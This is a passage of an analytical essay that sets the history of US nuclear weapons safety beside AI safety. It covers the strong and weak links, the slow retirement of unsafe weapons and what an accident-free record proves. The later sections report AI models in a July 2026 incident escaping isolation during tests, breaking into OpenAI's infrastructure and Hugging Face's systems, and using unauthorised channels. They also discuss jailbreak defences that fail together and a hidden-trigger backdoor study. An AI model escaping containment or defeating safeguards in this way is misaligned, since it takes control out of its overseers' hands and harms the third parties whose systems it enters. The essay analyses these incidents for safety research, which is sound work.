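Walske's limits also have gaps. According to Rowan's chapter in Ahn and colleagues, they cap the chance of a nuclear detonation once an accident has happened, but not how often accidents happen. They cover malfunctions inside a warhead that is receiving no outside signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. Read literally, this condition excludes a stray current from the aircraft's wiring, which was the danger at Goldsboro. The limits also do not cover the scattering of plutonium, which was the only harm the bombs at Palomares and Thule did.

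Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to increase development times or costs. He was wrong, because nobody yet knew how to show that a weapon met them.

### Burned circuit boards

Sandia created a department for nuclear weapon safety in July 1968, headed by Stevens. He distrusted the usual method, in which analysts estimated a failure rate for each part and multiplied the rates together. Military contractors were producing combined estimates as low as one in 100 billion without accident data to support them.

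Stevens's staff tested the method on an imaginary electric stove, which they chose because its switches resembled those of an early nuclear weapon and its wiring diagram was not secret. Even Sandia's fastest scientific computer could not work through all the ways the stove's circuits might fail dangerously. Stevens decided that safety had to depend on a few parts whose behaviour in an accident the engineers could predict and demonstrate.

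A group under Stan Spray then burned, crushed and overheated weapon components. Designers had assumed that circuits would stay separate if nothing connected them. Spray's group found that heat could char the plastic around a circuit board, turning it from an insulator into a conductor. Crushing could push separate circuits together. Melted solder could break a connection, then flow back and restore it. By early 1972 the engineers had concluded that, within a certain range of temperatures and times, they should expect short circuits in every type of circuit-board plastic they had tested. One of the damaged boards came from the warhead for the Walleye glide bomb, which had just gone into production. Sandia stopped production, recalled the few finished units and added fuses.

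These results undermined the reasoning behind older weapons. A wiring diagram shows which currents can reach the detonators of an intact bomb, but after a fire the bomb may have connections that nobody drew. The engineers responded with three design principles:

- **Isolation.** A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the detonators and keeps electricity out. The only ways through it are "strong links", tough switches that stay open in an accident.
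- **Incompatibility.** A strong link closes only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The Goldsboro switch would move for any 28-volt current, but the new ones needed a particular pattern of pulses. A pattern of 24 pulses, each either long or short, has nearly 17 million versions.
- **Inoperability.** Inside the barrier is a "weak link", a part that the bomb needs in order to explode and that fails early in an accident. In a fire, the weak link fails while the strong links are still holding, so the bomb is dead before the barrier gives way.

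Under the third principle, the heat that threatens the barrier also disables the bomb. Engineers therefore don't have to predict the whole course of a fire. They only have to show that a part the bomb needs to detonate fails before the barrier does, which they can test in an oven. But both parts have to be exposed to the same fire, so designers must place them close together.

None of this kept plutonium from scattering. Sandia and Los Alamos had also worked on a bomb whose explosives would not go off even in a crash, but the protective casing made it too big and heavy to appeal to the Air Force. The later solution was insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident.

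### Sixteen years from warning to withdrawal

New weapons could include these features from the start. The dispute was over thousands of older weapons, many of them loaded on bombers kept on the ground, ready to take off within minutes. Peurifoy, who took over weapon development at Sandia in 1973, wanted to modify or retire them. Six years earlier he had declined to publish a colleague's report calling for safety reforms. Stevens says the report lacked the evidence to support its conclusions.

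The first resistance came from within Sandia, where some senior managers argued in February 1974 that modifying the old weapons would suggest the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace them anyway, and that the money should go to research. Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, still sent a formal letter to the Atomic Energy Commission on 15 November. He recommended retiring or modifying seven types of air-delivered weapon by 1985 and replacing four others with new designs. In the meantime, he said, the older weapons should be kept on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

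Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions", chiefly requests for more studies. Two senior officials reacted angrily when Spray showed them burned components. One of the studies concluded that engineers could not calculate how unsafe the older weapons were in some accidents. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, since no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred. They treated that record as evidence about a risk that their own experts had just said they could not measure.

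The military had better reasons for resisting new safety devices. The White House budget office put the cost of modifying the two most common bombs at $360 million, and many weapons were due to be replaced anyway. Officers also had reason to distrust safety devices. In the 1960s, a mechanism meant to make a submarine missile's warhead safer worked so badly that the Navy had almost no confidence the warhead would explode when fired, and all of the warheads had to be replaced. Peurifoy recalled that the Air Force supported new safety devices as long as they required no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for crews and none of its own money.

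In 1979 the Defense Department agreed in principle to improve the stockpile, but it accepted only two of the proposed modification programmes. Two accidents followed within a week in September 1980. In one, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told senators that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been "worse than Chernobyl". The comparison fits a release of plutonium but provides little evidence about the odds of a nuclear detonation.

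A technician working on a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool, which pierced a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 others. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, and it landed near a road without exploding. Its safety features had therefore survived a much harsher test than the weapons at Grand Forks had faced.

Even so, work to modify the Mark 28 bomb, begun in 1984, stopped a year later for lack of money. By 1988 the Mark 28 and the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, were the only weapons of concern still in service. The deadlock broke when Peurifoy briefed a visiting senator, John Glenn, in April 1989. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, who raised it with the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported the dispute, and in June Cheney temporarily took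 the SRAM-A off alert. A joint study in July confirmed that the missile's safety was inadequate, and on 9 December Cheney made the removal permanent. Stevens regarded the SRAM-A as the last deficient weapon to leave alert, sixteen years after Fowler's letter.

Stevens took part in this dispute and names his opponents, so his account of their motives should be read with some caution. The dates and decisions alone show that the institutions were slow to act on what they knew, but also that the organisation could learn. Peurifoy refused to approve new weapons without the new devices, and designs that included them entered the stockpile from the late 1970s.

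### What an unbroken record proves

When Stevens read the military's accident reports in 1968, he found 23 weapons that had been directly exposed to fire without a nuclear detonation. If each exposure independently had the same chance *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none in 23 would be (1 − *p*)²³, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent. The record therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 12 per cent per exposure. The true risk could be far lower, but showing from experience alone that it was below one in a million would take about three million exposures without a detonation.

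The exposures were neither alike nor independent. Several weapons may have been in the same fire. If the 23 weapons had been in only ten separate fires, and weapons in the same fire always behaved alike, the upper limit would rise to 26 per cent. A bomb without its nuclear capsule could not have produced a nuclear detonation, so it should not count as a test.

Counting all of the 1,200 or more weapons involved in incidents up to 1968 lowers the upper limit to 0.25 per cent, but only for the average incident. Including minor mishaps, such as a warhead that fell four feet from a truck, lowers the figure without providing any more evidence about crashes and fires.

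The number of accidents is better evidence of improved safety than the absence of detonations. The official list has 31 accidents from 1950 to 1968, and only one, Damascus, from 1969 to 1980. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 20 in the second period. If accidents happen at random, the chance of seeing one or none is less than one in ten million, so luck cannot explain the drop. The list is incomplete (Grand Forks is not on it), but the gaps would have to be enormous to explain the drop. Most of the drop came before any weapon with the new safety devices was in service, so the main cause was probably the end of airborne alert, which had kept bombers flying with nuclear weapons aboard.

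Better hardware then made the remaining accidents less dangerous. Peurifoy, who had spent years criticising the stockpile, wrote in 2012 that every type of weapon in it met the 1968 limits. There has also been no accidental nuclear detonation anywhere in more than eighty years, and no officially listed American accident since 1980. Together, these facts make a strong case for the safeguards. The case is strongest for recent American weapons, and does little to show that the weapons of the 1960s were safe.

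Rowan's chapter in Ahn and colleagues calls the record "extraordinary" but questions how well anyone can measure the remaining risk. The laboratories and departments that build and deploy the weapons also assess their safety each year, although outside experts review some of the work. Their estimates can miss accidents that nobody has imagined, or connections between failures that appear only in a severe accident. The public can't tell how fully the estimates account for human error once weapons are deployed. Rowan cites an analysis of a Navy procedure that gave a well-trained operator a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake at one step, without evidence for the number. After three decades of work on the problem, Stevens wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", in a passage that the National Security Archive quotes.

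## How the accident record is applied to powerful AI

Writers on AI safety often mention nuclear history but seldom examine weapons accidents. The fullest use of them is in a thread on the forum LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, started it in mid-2013 with the post *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He set out a hopeful argument, outlined by another researcher, Carl Shulman, that visible signs will precede powerful AI, leaders will respond with safety measures, and those measures will be good enough. Muehlhauser was not persuaded, because he put the chance of no visible signs above 10 per cent and thought leaders often fail to act even with plenty of warning.

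After Schlosser's book came out that September, Muehlhauser added long extracts from it to the thread, covering Walske's limits, Sandia's burned circuit boards, and lightning strikes on four Jupiter missiles in Italy. In two of the warheads, the lightning released tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion, into the core. The Air Force put up metal towers to draw the lightning away but did not change the warheads. Muehlhauser wrote that he was only collecting passages, not analysing them, so the thread contains material for an argument that he did not make there. He had already given his own answer, "probably not", in *Elites and AI* on 15 June, so the accidents can't have been the basis for his pessimism.

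Published arguments rely on disasters more familiar than nuclear weapons accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) builds its section on organisational risk around the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and a 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. Nuclear weapons come up only in asides, none of which is about a Broken Arrow. One concerns Arkhipov, another a former launch officer's claim that the Air Force once set the unlocking codes for its missiles to eight zeros, and a third the fear that the first bomb test might ignite the atmosphere.

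*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It cites Sagan's book for its theory but discusses no weapons accident. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase for the way an organisation comes to accept a breach of its safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. Barkett and colleagues find four causes. Pressure to launch or sell forces those who urge caution to prove their case. Each uneventful flight or release looks like evidence of safety. Division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee.

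They think all four are at work in AI companies but admit they cannot prove it. Resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies would also fit companies that are learning. As a test, they propose treating changes that follow new safety findings as signs of learning, and changes that follow competitors' moves as signs of drift. All three of their cases ended in disaster because they chose cases for the quality of the investigations. The cases can therefore show how drift happens, but not how often it leads to catastrophe. The weapons record is useful here because the American arsenal had similar faults for decades without an accidental nuclear detonation.

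People who apply this history to AI worry about different outcomes. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on accidents involving Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. They reject talk of existential risk from future AI because they think it distracts from how harm arises in the systems people already use.

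Three inferences in these works can be tested against the weapons record: high stakes do not by themselves produce adequate safety, several safeguards may fail together, and safety figures mean little without tests in abnormal conditions. OpenAI's documents on a July 2026 incident give a current example of each.

### Whether high stakes are enough

Muehlhauser's hopeful argument depends on leaders responding adequately once they see a danger. A clear counterexample is that the last deficient weapon was not taken off alert until sixteen years after Sandia's formal warning. This case refutes the claim that high stakes guarantee adequate safety, but a single case can't show how often safety is inadequate when the stakes are high.

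Hendrycks and colleagues present the Challenger disaster as one that happened without much competition, since the space race had faded by 1986. Barkett and colleagues blame pressure to keep to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. Both accounts can be right, because an agency can put itself under pressure without a rival. If so, ending the race between AI companies would remove only one source of haste.

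According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, several of its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which can be reasonable when a developer needs to find out the worst a model can do. But isolation matters most when other safeguards are reduced, and it failed here even though the company was testing for this kind of danger.

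Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that their concern is no longer hypothetical. They don't compare it with bomb accidents, and the comparison is loose because Strategic Air Command knew that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, whereas OpenAI had less reason to expect a catastrophe from one test. The incident shows that awareness of a hazard did not ensure containment, but it doesn't show how the company would behave if it believed that a failure would kill millions.

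### Layers that fail together

AI developers increasingly rely on redundancy, which they call "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this protection depends on safeguards failing independently. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are unrelated, but 10 per cent when they always fail in the same circumstances. The crash at Goldsboro showed that a single shared cause can remove most of the protection.

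In a theoretical study, Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques across seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier measurement of seven defences against "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model break its rules. These defences included text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. In all fifteen measurable pairs, the defences tended to fail together, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75, where 0 means no association. More attacks got past the whole stack than multiplying the individual failure rates predicted.

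When the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty, almost all of the correlation between different kinds of defence disappeared. The defences may therefore share no particular flaw, but they can still fail together on hard attacks. Suppose that two filters each miss 1 per cent of easy attacks and 50 per cent of hard ones, and that half of all attacks are hard. Each filter misses 25.5 per cent overall, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 6.5 per cent will get past both. The true figure is 12.5 per cent, and it rises to 25 per cent if an attacker sends only hard attacks.

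Using one AI system to check another may not provide an independent safeguard either. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of their experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which also had substantial failures in common. It also reports that, across many pairs of models, more capable models make more similar errors.

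In July, OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, communicated through unauthorised channels, and reached the internet and other organisations' systems. OpenAI did not itself compare this to the Goldsboro accident, in which the aircraft's break-up defeated two precautions at once. Barkett and colleagues describe the models as escaping through one exploit after another, which differs from a common-cause failure like Goldsboro's except where several barriers depended on the same infrastructure. In either case, it would be wrong to multiply together the odds of each barrier failing, because a model skilled enough to defeat one barrier is more likely than average to defeat the next.

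### Safety figures from normal conditions

Walske set separate limits for normal storage and for accidents because good performance in one is weak evidence of good performance in the other. Boeing assumed the opposite about a flight-control subsystem in the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing offered regulators the subsystem's record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence that it was safe in the airliner. The subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX, and nobody told the pilots about key differences.

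AI systems can also have flaws that ordinary use does not reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues describe KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Researchers searching for weaknesses found a flaw that let human amateurs beat it consistently. Its wins in ordinary games had not revealed the flaw. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model behaved badly only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Tests without the trigger would have produced a very good safety score but missed this behaviour.

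OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is evidence that the public product had protection that the internal test lacked, but recognising a known attack afterwards is easier than catching a new one from a model that is trying to avoid detection. Again, OpenAI does not compare this to Sandia's work. The equivalent of Stan Spray's oven would be to test those guardrails against capable models, in conditions their designers had not planned for, and publish how often the guardrails failed.

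AI companies have one advantage over Sandia here. They can repeat such a test thousands of times without destroying anything.

### How AI differs from a bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Hatz argues that a cautionary lesson doesn't require close similarity, in reply to a common objection that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is software that has uses throughout the economy and that inspectors cannot easily detect, and private companies lead its development. Her main example is the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which she uses to warn against AI agreements that would lock in one country's lead.

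The literature she reviews is mostly about arms races, treaties and international agencies. Its work on safety draws on the regulation of nuclear power, and she cites neither Sagan nor Schlosser. Her search terms, which included "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about accidents, may partly explain this. Even Ord's contribution is about Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, from which he concludes that AI developers can't count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work.

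Hatz's reply successfully defends the claim that high stakes do not guarantee safety, because a counterexample from another field still counts. It does not justify using the probability of a nuclear weapons accident as an estimate for AI, because the two fields differ in ways that matter. Some of these differences suggest a higher risk for AI, and others a lower one.

Sandia's strong links depended on the fact that a bomb has no goals and does not adapt to its safeguards. A fire is very unlikely to produce the right pattern of 24 pulses, but a capable AI agent could search for the pattern, steal it or persuade someone to send it. Accident statistics would therefore understate the danger from an AI system that works against its safeguards. However, developers can train a model to refuse a harmful order or report a fault. The model itself can then act as a safeguard, which a bomb cannot do,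 although this protection disappears if the training fails.

Physicists also understand bombs far better than anyone understands large AI models, which makes AI look riskier. Even with that understanding, Sandia's engineers failed to foresee that a charred circuit board would conduct electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument from reactors, which have accidents even though they rest on solid theory. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that the redundancy used in hardware is less applicable to software, and that the failure odds of AI safeguards are harder to assess. A second copy of a program doesn't protect against a bug, because both copies contain it, whereas two copies of a switch may wear out at different times.

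The scale also differs, since the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time of Walske's letter, while more than a billion people use AI. If each of a billion people used a system once a day and it failed once in a million uses, there would be 1,000 failures every day. Nearly all of them would be harmless, so the comparison exaggerates the danger unless it counts only failures that could lead to catastrophe. Although nobody can recall a model that has leaked, a company can update a model on its own servers for every user at once, whereas the military had to modify or retire old bombs one by one.

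Frequent small failures should help people learn. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) examines 92 incidents from a public database, only eight of which involved malicious intent. Sandia had to judge the danger of fire from just 23 weapons that had been exposed to it. A large number of incidents is not enough, however, if the reports do not reach the engineers who need them, as happened at Sandia.

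*AI Safety* (2024) argues that a safeguard that only postpones an AI system's first failure could make that failure worse, because the system could become more powerful before it fails. Similarly, a rock climber who is certain to fall is better off without chalk, because chalk lets her climb higher first. The argument is valid if failure is certain and nobody learns anything from the delay. Small failures that people report and repair undermine both assumptions. Hiding such failures, or preventing them without understanding the cause, would make the analogy more accurate.

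### Better organisations or less deployment

High reliability theory suggests running the dangerous system better. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a strong safety culture, close study of near misses and several layers of defence, though they warn that these practices won't solve every problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies similar habits to research, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. Normal accident theory suggests making the system simpler and its parts less tightly connected, or not using it at all. Kroll and colleagues lean this way, preferring designs that remove a hazard to designs that add controls.

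Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. A well-run organisation can be very safe for years while its staff gradually depart from written procedure, leaving them unready when an emergency demands close coordination. On this account, good management postpones accidents, perhaps for longer than the system will be in use.

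The weapons record supports reducing exposure more strongly than most writing on AI does. Accidents probably became rarer mainly because airborne alert ended, though it was relatively easy to give up because missiles already served much of its purpose. Dung and Mai point out that a ban on anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would be safe, but that hardly anyone would accept it because the benefits of better systems are too great. The practical equivalent for AI would be to give up particular uses that are dangerous and not very valuable, such as testing a model's hacking skills on machines with any route to the internet.

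OpenAI's plan after the July incident mostly adds controls: stronger network protection, confined execution, more monitoring and further training of the models. Confinement also loosens the connections between systems, as Perrow would advise. Barkett and colleagues would go further and require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, judged by people who do not answer to those under pressure to release the model.

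They also want outside evaluators who are funded independently of the developer, can get access without its cooperation, and can publish what they find. Developers have taken some steps in this direction. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with two nonprofit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on a third-party assessment of how its models had behaved. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent firms published their own accounts on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, but that the company had still not disclosed everything.

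That was about five weeks after OpenAI announced the incident, whereas the Pentagon's 1967 compilation took 56 years to reach the public. But the evaluators had access because OpenAI chose to work with them, which falls short of what Barkett and colleagues recommend. Access alone would not be enough, since even Peurifoy, a senior insider, needed a senator's help to get the last unsafe weapons off alert.
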